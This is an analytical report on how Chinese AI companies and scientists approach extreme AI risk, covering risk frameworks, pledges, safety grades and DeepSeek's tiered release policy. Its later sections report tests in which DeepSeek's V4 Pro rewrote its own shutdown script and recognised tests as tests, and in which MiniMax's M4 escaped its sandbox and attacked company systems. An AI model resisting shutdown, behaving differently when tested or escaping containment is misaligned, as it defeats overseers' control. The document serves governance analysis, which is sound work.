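Much evidence suggests that Chinese founders are politically cautious. Wang argues that they have learned that the state decides what AI is for and what limits apply to it, so they don't offer grand theories of their own. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for five years after he criticised financial regulators. More recently, the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, and then blocked the deal.

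But extreme risk isn't a forbidden subject. Xue discussed AI's dangers in *People's Daily*, and the new governance framework covers AI that improves itself. If founders were only avoiding a dangerous topic, they should have started talking about it more once the government took it up. Wang's examples suggest a somewhat different fear, of being prominent. Ma's mistake was criticising officials, which he could have done on any subject. A professor who advises the government is expected to have opinions on policy, but a rich founder who voices them may look like a rival source of authority, even when he agrees with the government.

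Caution towards foreigners may be a separate matter. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported that Chinese technology companies had refused to meet advisers to the US Congress who were visiting on a fact-finding trip. Observers saw the refusal as part of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. But the visitors had also arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models, and a company in that position has good legal reasons to avoid American officials, whatever Beijing wants. Either way, the founders seem to be more open at home. Yang and Lin made their remarks at a summit in Beijing in January, so foreigners who pay attention only to what they say abroad will probably underestimate how much they have thought about AI risk.

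Secrecy only partly explains why a company says little about AI risk. It explains why a company won't discuss its unreleased models or test results, but a founder can say that AI might escape human control without revealing any secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic keep many secrets, yet their chief executives often talk about catastrophe.

A better commercial explanation is that Chinese companies have less to gain from warning about AI risk. If *Global Times* is even partly right that warnings help the leading American companies by encouraging rules that slow down their competitors, those competitors have no reason to issue warnings too. A company that gives away its model weights would also be telling users that the model they had just downloaded might be dangerous. These concerns could keep a founder quiet even if he privately agreed with everything Yao says.

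Liang has said so little about AI risk that it is hard to rule out indifference. Yang and Lin don't seem indifferent, since each raised the danger himself before an audience that had come to hear about models.

The explanation that the founders and their staff have different priorities fits what they have said. Liang talked about innovation and Chen about jobs, Yan was concerned about monopoly, and Wu looked forward to superintelligence. Yang mentioned the threat to humanity and went straight on to what the world would lose by stopping. The explanation also fits the students, who were hopeful but aware of the risks. But it probably doesn't fully explain DeepSeek, because a company that merely had other priorities would have no reason to stop talking about those too, as DeepSeek did for most of 2025.

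Several of these explanations would keep a worried founder as quiet as an unworried one, so silence should hardly change an outsider's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of worried founders and 95 percent of unworried ones say nothing about extreme risk. An outsider who starts at even odds that a particular founder is worried should lower that estimate only to about 49 percent if the founder says nothing, but raise it to about 67 percent if the founder brings up the danger unprompted. On figures like these, a few sentences from Yang in January are better evidence about Moonshot than a year and a half of silence from Liang is about DeepSeek.

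## People and documents that link the scientists to the companies

A founder who says nothing about extreme risk may still have picked up the scientists' views from a former professor, or from guidelines that his staff helped to write. Several such links exist, mostly through Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

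### Former executives, professors and students

Zhang Ya-Qin has held the most senior company post of any of the scientists. He was president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019, before chatbots became a business. Still, he shows that someone who has helped run a large technology company can take the danger seriously. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised a December 2025 lecture in which he warned that the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium. He also thought that truly autonomous general intelligence was 15 to 20 years away. A company founder could accept both judgments and still see no reason to delay the next model.

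Zhou Bowen previously worked at IBM and JD.com. Neither is one of China's frontier AI companies, so his years there don't connect him to anyone who decides whether to release a frontier model.

Wang Jian (王坚) has a closer connection to one of the companies, Alibaba, because he founded Alibaba Cloud. Since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute set up by the Zhejiang provincial government. In 2024 he signed a declaration urging countries to cooperate on AI safety risks, and in February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved his appointment to its scientific panel on AI. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so he has no mandate from Alibaba, though a foreign diplomat might easily think he speaks for the company. His job at Zhejiang Lab also gives him no authority over Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models.

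At Zhipu, the two groups overlap. The company grew out of technology transferred from Tsinghua, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Tang Jie and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, have both signed IDAIS statements and presumably have a say in whether the company releases a model.

Tsinghua is also connected to other companies through former students. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot worked with Tang as an undergraduate, and Yao Shunyu, the Tencent researcher, graduated from the elite computer science programme that Andrew Yao founded. Liang Wenfeng studied elsewhere, at Zhejiang University. These ties are poor evidence of a shared view. Yang was Tang's student about a decade before Tang signed anything on extreme risk, and presumably learned computer science from him rather than opinions about treaties. The ties do make influence easier,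 because a former student can call his professor and will probably answer if the professor calls him, but outsiders can't tell whether such contact takes place.

DeepSeek has disclosed that a company ethics committee must approve publishing the weights of any model above the lowest of three risk levels (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law, policy and product. It invites outside experts only when it sees a need, so an outside scientist could advise it but presumably wouldn't vote.

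### How the yellow and red lines work

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they hoped developers would adopt. Version 2.0 followed a year later. Both versions set red lines, and yellow lines that warn when a model is getting close to a red one.

The idea of the yellow line is older than the framework. *Towards AI-45° Law*, which set out Zhou's slogan at length, proposed in December 2024 that models below the line should need only basic testing and those above it stronger assurance. The Venice signatories had proposed almost the same arrangement three months earlier, under the name "early-warning thresholds". The paper also presents the yellow line as an extension of existing company policies, including Anthropic's, so the idea probably came from American industry as well as from the dialogues.

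Under the framework, a developer checking whether its new model is a biological risk first describes the harm, such as someone without specialist training using the model to obtain a dangerous pathogen. It then looks up the red line, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes from version 1.0 as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Next it tests the model. The framework suggests WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory research tasks.

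The developer uses the results to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. If the zone is yellow, it adds safeguards and seeks authorisation before going further, repeating the process until the remaining risk is acceptable. If the zone is red, it restricts the model's release or even its further development. A person or group inside the company, such as a risk committee, has to make sure staff carry out these steps.

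A high test score doesn't automatically put a model over the red line. A model could answer questions about pathogens better than most biologists and still be little help to a person who can't keep a cell culture alive. In the version for open weights, Tse and colleagues recommend weighing together what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. That seems sensible, but a company that badly wants to publish its model would have plenty of room to argue that the model is only yellow.

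The Shanghai laboratory immediately applied version 1.0 to existing models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none of them crossed a red line in any of seven risk areas, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Zhou co-authored the report's February 2026 edition (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), so at least one of the prominent scientists has put his name to the method.

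Most of the yellow-zone safeguards are designed for models that the company runs on its own servers. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu published the document by Tse and colleagues as a companion for open-weight models. It changes what a developer should do in each zone.

| Zone | Model on the company's servers | Model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Publish, if the risk stays acceptable even after someone retrains the model to do harm |
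| Yellow | Check users, filter requests and answers, watch how customers use it | Release in stages, or only to approved users, or keep it on the company's servers for now |
| Red | Restrict release or development | Suspend publication; if the weights are already out, only others' defences remain |

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get it to do. The same model can therefore be rated green as an online service and yellow as a download.

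### Which companies have taken it up

In November 2025, four months after version 1.0 appeared, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found no published safety framework at three of them (*Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025). These were evidently DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud, the last three companies listed in the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

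Zhou's publications page at Tsinghua lists the Shanghai test report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", without naming a company. Zhipu and DeepSeek are the only companies known to have used the framework, both at the end of 2026.

Zhipu has gone further, since it is a named co-author of the companion document and three of its employees contributed to it. It has adopted the red and yellow lines of version 2.0, which others wrote, as its own, and that is one sign that the scientists have a mandate to speak for it. But the lines are advice to developers in general. Tse and colleagues write that they don't offer definitive answers, and Zhipu doesn't promise anywhere to suspend a particular release. A foreign official can quote the document as Zhipu's view of good practice, but not as a forecast of what Zhipu will do with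 its next model.

The document also covers only some of the scientists' concerns. It adopts red lines that cover loss of control, but its survey of risks excludes that danger on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Misuse gets most of the attention. A reader could agree with the whole document and still find Yao's warning about a new species far-fetched.

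It is also unclear who influenced whom. Tse and colleagues cite Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release because the company let vetted security partners test the model before publishing the weights. That release began in August 2026, three months before the document came out. Zhipu may have been following version 2.0, which appeared in July, or the document may simply describe what Zhipu had already decided to do.

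DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is evidence that the framework influenced the policy's wording, even though DeepSeek's founder hasn't signed any of the IDAIS statements.

### The standards group

Zhou can also reach the companies through national standards. On 20 March 2026, TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, announced a working group on the subject and made him its chair. AI Safety in China lists four vice-chairs, all from state bodies:

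- Zhang Zhen (张震), from the national cybersecurity emergency team;
- Wei Kai (魏凯), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology;
- Sheng Xiaobao (盛小宝), from a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police;
- Hou Yuanwei (侯元伟), from a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology.

None of the five leaders works for a company. Company engineers may well be among the ordinary members, but this isn't publicly confirmed. Companies do take part in the committee's other work, since they helped draft the government's risk framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

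At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. The priorities TC260 published four days later were more ordinary, and include grading the security of AI applications, protecting personal data, and making rules for chatbots that imitate people. They also include agents and guardrails, which could cover some work on loss of control, but they do not name biological weapons. The vice-chairs include a police research institute and two cybersecurity bodies, so the group may spend much of its time on the "security" side of *anquan*, regardless of what its chair would prefer.

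Wei, who has signed an IDAIS statement and holds a post in the AI Industry Alliance, is perhaps as important a link as Zhou. In February 2026 his academy added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions. If Chinese companies are ever required to test for something proposed in the dialogues, the requirement could plausibly come through him.

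The group has no known mandate from the companies, and an outsider can infer little about the founders' opinions from those of its leaders. It matters because it could influence the companies through standards, which the state can make them follow. In its first weeks, the group had a plan of work but no such influence yet.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is involved in nearly all of these links. It describes itself as an independent social enterprise that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, is a contributor to the document with Zhipu, and the workshops on open weights that Concordia held in Paris and Shanghai in 2026 also contributed to that document. In July it held a safety forum in Shanghai where Zhou, Xue and Yoshua Bengio spoke. It also co-hosted an unofficial dialogue on AI crises near the Munich Security Conference, with two Tsinghua centres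 and several Western institutes.

Concordia AI also tests models. In November 2026, DeepSeek paid it to examine a model called V4 Pro 0813. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings.

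The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas tested, including cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. But it beat human baselines on some biological tests, and it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get around its safety training.

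In one set of tests, where the model could rewrite a script meant to shut it down, it did so in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails (filters that a company adds around a model) and in 12 percent with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised tests of this kind as tests, which makes the figures hard to interpret. Even so, they are somewhat at odds with the decision to leave loss of control out of the risk survey in the Zhipu document, which Concordia AI co-wrote and published in the same month. If guardrails do reduce a model's resistance to being shut down, publishing its weights makes that problem worse, because guardrails on a company's servers don't apply to downloaded copies.

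DeepSeek took some risk by paying for a report that it couldn't edit, and a company that cared only about appearances might have wanted a veto. This is better evidence about DeepSeek than any professor's signature. DeepSeek may have commissioned the report because it worries about its models, because it wants European customers, or for both reasons. The European Union uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice requires the developers of such models to evaluate them.

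Concordia AI also writes *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter from which many foreigners learn about the subject. Recent headlines include Zhipu's staged release, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on what Moonshot's Kimi will do in cyberattacks. Each is a step forward in its way, but Concordia AI has reasons to notice progress. It needs the companies' goodwill to get invited in, and it sells advice. Its work also looks more worthwhile if Chinese companies take up its ideas, so it has a stake in reporting that a developer has adopted the framework.

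The evaluator also has commercial ties to DeepSeek's competitors. In November it published guidance with Zhipu and scored Zhipu's GLM 5.3 as a comparison in a report that DeepSeek paid for. Both relationships are public, and nothing suggests that either affected the scores. Still, the evaluator is under pressure because DeepSeek can choose a different one next time, and an agreement about one report can't remove that pressure.

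Concordia AI publishes unfavourable findings as well as favourable ones. In May 2026 its newsletter reported that safety against loss of control was stagnating while safeguards against misuse improved, and in August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold. A reader can reasonably trust Concordia AI's account of what a company has published, which anyone can check, and be more careful about its judgement of how much the company's action matters.

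### Are these ties too weak to matter?

A sceptic could accept every link described here and still doubt that they matter much. Students often disagree with their professors, a president who left in 2019 knows little about this year's models, and a company can cite a framework simply to look responsible. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which Singer and his two co-authors based on their longer paper, found that the scientists' own association had taken little substantive action against large-scale risks by 2025. The sceptic might therefore doubt that a lecture or a footnote would achieve more than the scientists did with a national platform.

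The usual reply is that ideas tend to reach companies this way before any rule requires them. Someone has to define a threshold before a company can adopt it, and engineers are more likely to read a document if they know the people who wrote it. Singer and colleagues make a similar argument about governments. In their account, concern about catastrophic risk spread from foreign researchers to Chinese institutions without a treaty and changed to suit local politics.

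The dates fit this reply fairly well. The Venice signatories proposed early-warning thresholds in September 2024, a Chinese paper took up the idea that December, and the Shanghai framework turned it into a procedure in July 2025. By the end of 2026, two companies that had published no safety framework a year earlier were using the framework's lines. But the dates would also fit if American developers and European regulators had influenced everyone, and the scientists had merely responded first. Models had also become much better at hacking in the meantime, which could have alarmed the companies without any influence from Tsinghua.

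The citations partly help to choose between these explanations. Zhipu and DeepSeek could have taken their categories entirely from Anthropic or the EU, but they chose to use a document from Shanghai. So the Chinese researchers seem to have supplied at least some of the terms these companies now use to describe danger, even if something else made the companies want a policy. A foreign official who meets DeepSeek can now ask which red lines it checked before publishing a model, and expect its staff to understand the question.

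## What the companies promised and what they did

At least six of China's nine frontier AI companies promised in December 2024 to test their models for severe dangers. DeepSeek was one of them, and it took two more years to publish rules on when it would withhold a model's weights. Between 2021 and September 2026, the nine companies released more than 850 models, nearly all without published safety results.

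### Two pledges

Sixteen companies from several countries signed the Seoul commitments at the AI summit of May 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies signed the commitments of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that takes guidance from China's industry ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found the two texts so similar, in places word for word, that he thought the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one.

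| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models to find severe threats | Much the same |
| Thresholds | Set red lines for frontier risks, and plan what to do if a model reaches one | Far less emphasis on red lines |
| Publication | Be open about what models can do and where they fall short | Much the same |
| Organisation | Set up structures inside the company to keep models safe | Much the same |
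| Open-source models | Less specific | Take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | A fuller set of security requirements |

The thresholds, or red lines, make the biggest difference because they require a developer to act on what its tests find. A developer that has promised only to red-team (attack its own model in search of weaknesses) can discover that the model gives real help to a would-be poisoner, release it anyway, and still have kept its promise. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to seem welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

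The two texts' commitments on testing may be less alike in practice than they look. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, points to standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. These define red-teaming as asking a model questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which the developer must update at least monthly. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories contributed to the standards. When China Media Project asked Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, both answered that the government was working hard to protect ethnic cultures, but named no programmes. Chinese companies also have internal benchmarks, so they may test whether a model helps people make pathogens, but signing the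 pledge doesn't show that they do.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The organisers had approached others beforehand, so their absence is more informative than absence from the IDAIS lists, where nobody knows who was invited. Singer cautions that these companies may still have been interested. The AIIA list has many more Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance, as well as Huawei and the security firm Qihoo 360.

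That fuller list is weaker evidence than it looks. An earlier pledge from the same alliance, in 2019 and 2020, became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects a pledge to become law has good reason to sign early and stay on good terms with the ministry, whether or not it intends to hold back a dangerous model.

The pledge came out again in July 2025, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead. AI Frontiers found that the new version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation, and that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the signatories. DeepSeek may have disliked the changes, or it may have been avoiding attention, as it did for most of that year. Either way, the new pledge gave foreigners no evidence that the scientists' association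 spoke for DeepSeek.

Few of the promises have clearly been kept. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Zhipu still had no published safety framework in June 2026. The guidance it co-wrote that November contained no promise about its own models. The companies have done somewhat better on the AIIA promises about organisation, since ByteDance has a new safety department and DeepSeek an ethics committee. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether the companies red-teamed their models as promised, though they can more easily check whether the companies published anything.

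### How many models came with safety results

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters report on findings by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. The firm looked for a published safety result for each of 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6 percent, and only nine models, or 1.1 percent, had one by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result for that particular model.

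The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a model. A developer may publish the same model in several sizes and then add versions for coding or images. If it tests the largest one thoroughly and releases nine smaller ones without a report, it scores 10 percent, even though it tested the one most likely to be dangerous. Including models from 2021, few of which could have helped anyone attack a power grid, also lowers the percentages.

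If we generously assume that only one release in ten was a leading model and that all 31 results belonged to those, the share rises from 3.6 percent to about 36 percent, and the share by launch from 1.1 percent to about 10 percent. Both are still minorities. However many releases are counted, the nine companies published nine safety results by launch in nearly six years, an average of one each. The timing matters for open weights because a bad result that appears a month after launch comes too late.

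The count also leaves out anything the companies did privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. They must have done some private testing, because any model legally launched in China has to be filed with the internet regulator and meet its standards. Officials have therefore presumably seen test results for many of the 813, though mostly about content. The state-affiliated academy behind the AIIA commitments also runs safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the academy's invitation to companies to register for the first batch of 2026. Companies that take part have their models tested even if they never publish the results.

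In other cases there may have been nothing to publish. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before it released its V3.2 model in December 2025. An outsider can't distinguish a company that tested and kept quiet from one that never tested, so the count alone doesn't justify accusing DeepSeek of negligence, nor should the company get credit for tests that nobody has seen.

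Private testing can be serious. MiniMax found some alarming abilities when it evaluated its M4 model, launched in December 2026, and outsiders know about them only because MiniMax chose to disclose them.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most detailed comparison with Western companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

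| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
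| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Three American companies scored well above everyone else. Below them, nationality doesn't explain much, since Zhipu and Alibaba both beat Elon Musk's xAI, and the French company Mistral came last. But all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where the institute considered tests the companies had carried out and ignored promises. This fits the SemiAnalysis count. DeepSeek's overall grade also fell from a D in the previous edition to an F.

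The Chinese companies did best on current harms, which include privacy, watermarking and performance on ordinary safety benchmarks. The reviewers thought the three companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative, and described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Chinese law has so far mostly concerned what chatbots may say, so a company can obey it without doing much about existential safety.

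A low grade can mean that a company does little or that it reveals little. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute is also an advocate, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 superintelligence statement, which the institute organised. That indicator can't account for an F in risk assessment, but it puts companies that disagree with the institute about superintelligence at a slight disadvantage.

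The seven reviewers included Zeng Yi and IDAIS co-founder Stuart Russell. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so Zeng may have graded DeepSeek more generously than the others did. Still, he helped produce public grades for Chinese companies, which someone who spoke for those companies would be unlikely to do.

The institute also found in the index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. Some cited what competitors might do. Any company's safety policy is therefore better evidence of what it intends when it writes the policy than of what it will do two years later if a rival is ahead.

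Concordia AI tests the models itself, so its monitoring doesn't depend on what companies disclose. In August 2026 it reported the severalfold rise in its measures of risk and said that several models had crossed what it considered a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for part of the rise. The rise is a trend across frontier models and doesn't show which Chinese company is careful. But it suggests that the models were becoming more dangerous at a time when most releases came without a safety report.

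### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will manage the risks of its models. The summary lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control. Only a month earlier, Zhipu and Concordia AI had left loss of control out of their survey of open-weight risks.

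*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes how DeepSeek's evaluators assess each kind of risk. They ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the danger enough. A model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to is a different problem from one that deceives them unprompted. The evaluators then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how unsure they are. They also record how much the release would add to the existing danger, both by itself and together with other releases.

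DeepSeek requires separate approvals to offer a model through its own website and API (the interface through which other companies' programs use the model) and to publish the model's weights. Before it publishes weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters it uses on its own servers, roughly as an attacker would have it.

DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk.

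| Tier | How the model compares in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), testing without filters, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
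| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis finds a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally; the ethics committee must also approve |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't decide its tier. A mediocre chatbot that was extremely good at hacking would be L3 for cyberattacks. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

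The ethics committee's seven or more members come from DeepSeek's own management and teams. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy also requires the people who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This second internal check should help, since an engineer whose bonus depends on a launch is a poor judge of whether to postpone it, but both groups presumably still answer to Liang Wenfeng.

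DeepSeek also promised to publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. In each card, the company is to confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, name the risks it covered, summarise the results (including any from outside testers) and explain its decision to release the model. Anyone can check whether it does this when the next model appears. If DeepSeek keeps the promise, all its future general-purpose models will have a result by launch, as the nine in the SemiAnalysis count did.

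### One model in the tiers

DeepSeek hasn't said which tier any of its models belongs in, but Concordia AI's November 2026 report on V4 Pro 0813 makes it possible to guess. Concordia AI compared that model with its predecessor, with Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol.

It found that V4 Pro could help people discover and exploit weaknesses in software but couldn't carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself. V4 Pro knew a lot about chemistry but didn't match the strongest models tested. People could spot its attempts at covert manipulation more easily than its predecessor's, and it had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself.

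Because the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area, it would be L1 for all four kinds of risk. DeepSeek could publish the weights after a standard assessment, without a red-line analysis or an ethics committee vote.

Yet this model often rewrote its shutdown script when it ran without filters. Its safety under attack also depended heavily on filters, which raised its scores by 18 to 47 points out of 100, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI warned that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities isn't necessarily safer to release.

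The standard assessment might catch such problems. DeepSeek's evaluators are supposed to look at a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and they could decide that a model which avoids being shut down needs more work, whatever its tier. But press accounts differ on what the tiers measure. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes L1 as a comparison of capabilities, while 程 refers to the model's risk. If tiers depend on capability, a weak but badly behaved model gets the lightest treatment, whereas a tier based on risk could in principle have been raised for V4 Pro because of its behaviour in the shutdown tests.

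### A threshold that rises with rivals' models

DeepSeek defines its tiers by comparison with other models, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. Suppose a single score measured hacking ability, and the strongest open-weight model scored 60 and the leading closed model 80. A new DeepSeek model that scored 85 would be L3, and DeepSeek couldn't publish it without a recorded margin of safety. A year later, the best open-weight model might score 90 and the best closed one 110. The DeepSeek model would then be L1, although it would be just as capable of hacking as before.

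DeepSeek's own releases can raise the threshold too. If its committee approved an L2 model with a score of 70 and DeepSeek published it, 70 would become the new standard for open weights, and the next model to score 69 would be L1. If Zhipu and Moonshot adopted the same rule, each time one company approved an L2 model, the next release would become easier for the other two, even if none of them meant to loosen its standards.

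This design is fairly reasonable for the line between L1 and L2. An attacker who can already download a model that scores 90 gains little from one that scores 85, so withholding the second would put DeepSeek at some disadvantage and protect hardly anyone. The design is less reasonable for the line between L2 and L3, which depends on closed models. A closed model stays under its developer's control, so attackers don't necessarily have unrestricted access to the same abilities. When OpenAI releases a better model, the bar for DeepSeek's L3 rises, but publishing a given set of weights remains just as dangerous.

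Red lines are supposed to be fixed. In L2 and L3, DeepSeek has to consider whether the model comes too close to a red line, regardless of what its competitors have published. But it requires that analysis only above the moving threshold, so a model near a red line could avoid the analysis because a rival had already reached the same level. DeepSeek's evaluators also record how much a release adds to the accumulated danger, and if they take that seriously, they might notice a gradual increase. DeepSeek relies on their judgement here and has set no numerical limits.

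DeepSeek picks the reference models, runs the tests, assigns the tier and appoints the committee, and no outside body has to confirm the result. The company has not promised to publish the full analysis behind a margin of safety. In the business outlet Yicai, Liu doubted that companies would follow their own rules when safety conflicted with commercial interests.

Outsiders could still detect some breaches. If DeepSeek published a model as L1 and it turned out to be the world's best open-weight model at hacking, they could use the weights to show that the tier was wrong. Proving a breach would be much harder for an L3 model that DeepSeek published on the basis of an internal margin. Outsiders could show that the model was dangerous, but DeepSeek could answer that its experts had judged the margin sufficient. So the policy constrains DeepSeek most where it only has to classify a model honestly,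 and least for the most capable models, which foreign governments would care about most.

Holding back an L3 model's weights wouldn't prove that DeepSeek was acting on safety concerns either. DeepSeek could still offer the model on its website and sell access to it, if it approved that separately, and many companies would like to do that with their best product for purely commercial reasons. Liang's long attachment to publishing weights makes a commercial motive less likely in his case, but outsiders would still need to know why DeepSeek kept the model closed. An explanation in the model card would be some help. A decision not to release a profitable model at all, either as weights or through DeepSeek's own services, would be much better evidence.

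The policy is still much more informative than the AIIA pledge. DeepSeek has described circumstances in which it won't do something it likes doing, and it has told customers, competitors and journalists what to look for. A company that never intended to hold anything back would have had less reason to write L3 down, though it might still have done so to reassure foreign customers or regulators. The timing also suggests outside pressure. DeepSeek published the policy about a week after Concordia AI's report on the shutdown tests and, according to 程, in the same week that OpenAI and Anthropic announced they would slow down.

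### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax went further in one respect, because it reported restricting a finished model. The company left some capabilities out of the public version of M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in *Global Times*. MiniMax planned to offer those capabilities separately to a limited number of domestic research institutions that met its compliance requirements.

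Its evaluations give some idea of why. According to MiniMax, M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It also combined several weaknesses to escape from its sandbox (a closed-off environment for running untrusted programs), gain higher privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company strengthened as a result.

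These are the cyber capabilities that the London signatories had warned about in April. If the account is accurate, MiniMax found a danger, kept part of a product from ordinary customers, and told the public. That is closer to what a foreign government wants to know than any founder's statement. But the announcement was also an advertisement for MiniMax, which has public shareholders to impress. A company that calls its model too good at hacking for general release is telling customers and investors that it has caught up with the Americans.

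How well the restriction works depends on how MiniMax made it. If MiniMax trained the public version to refuse hacking requests, someone with the weights could probably train it to stop refusing. If MiniMax removed the capability or kept the stronger version on its own servers, the restriction should last longer. Ma reports that Chinese companies including MiniMax and DeepSeek have begun to delay publishing the weights of frontier models, but gives no dates for M4 and doesn't explain how MiniMax made the restriction.

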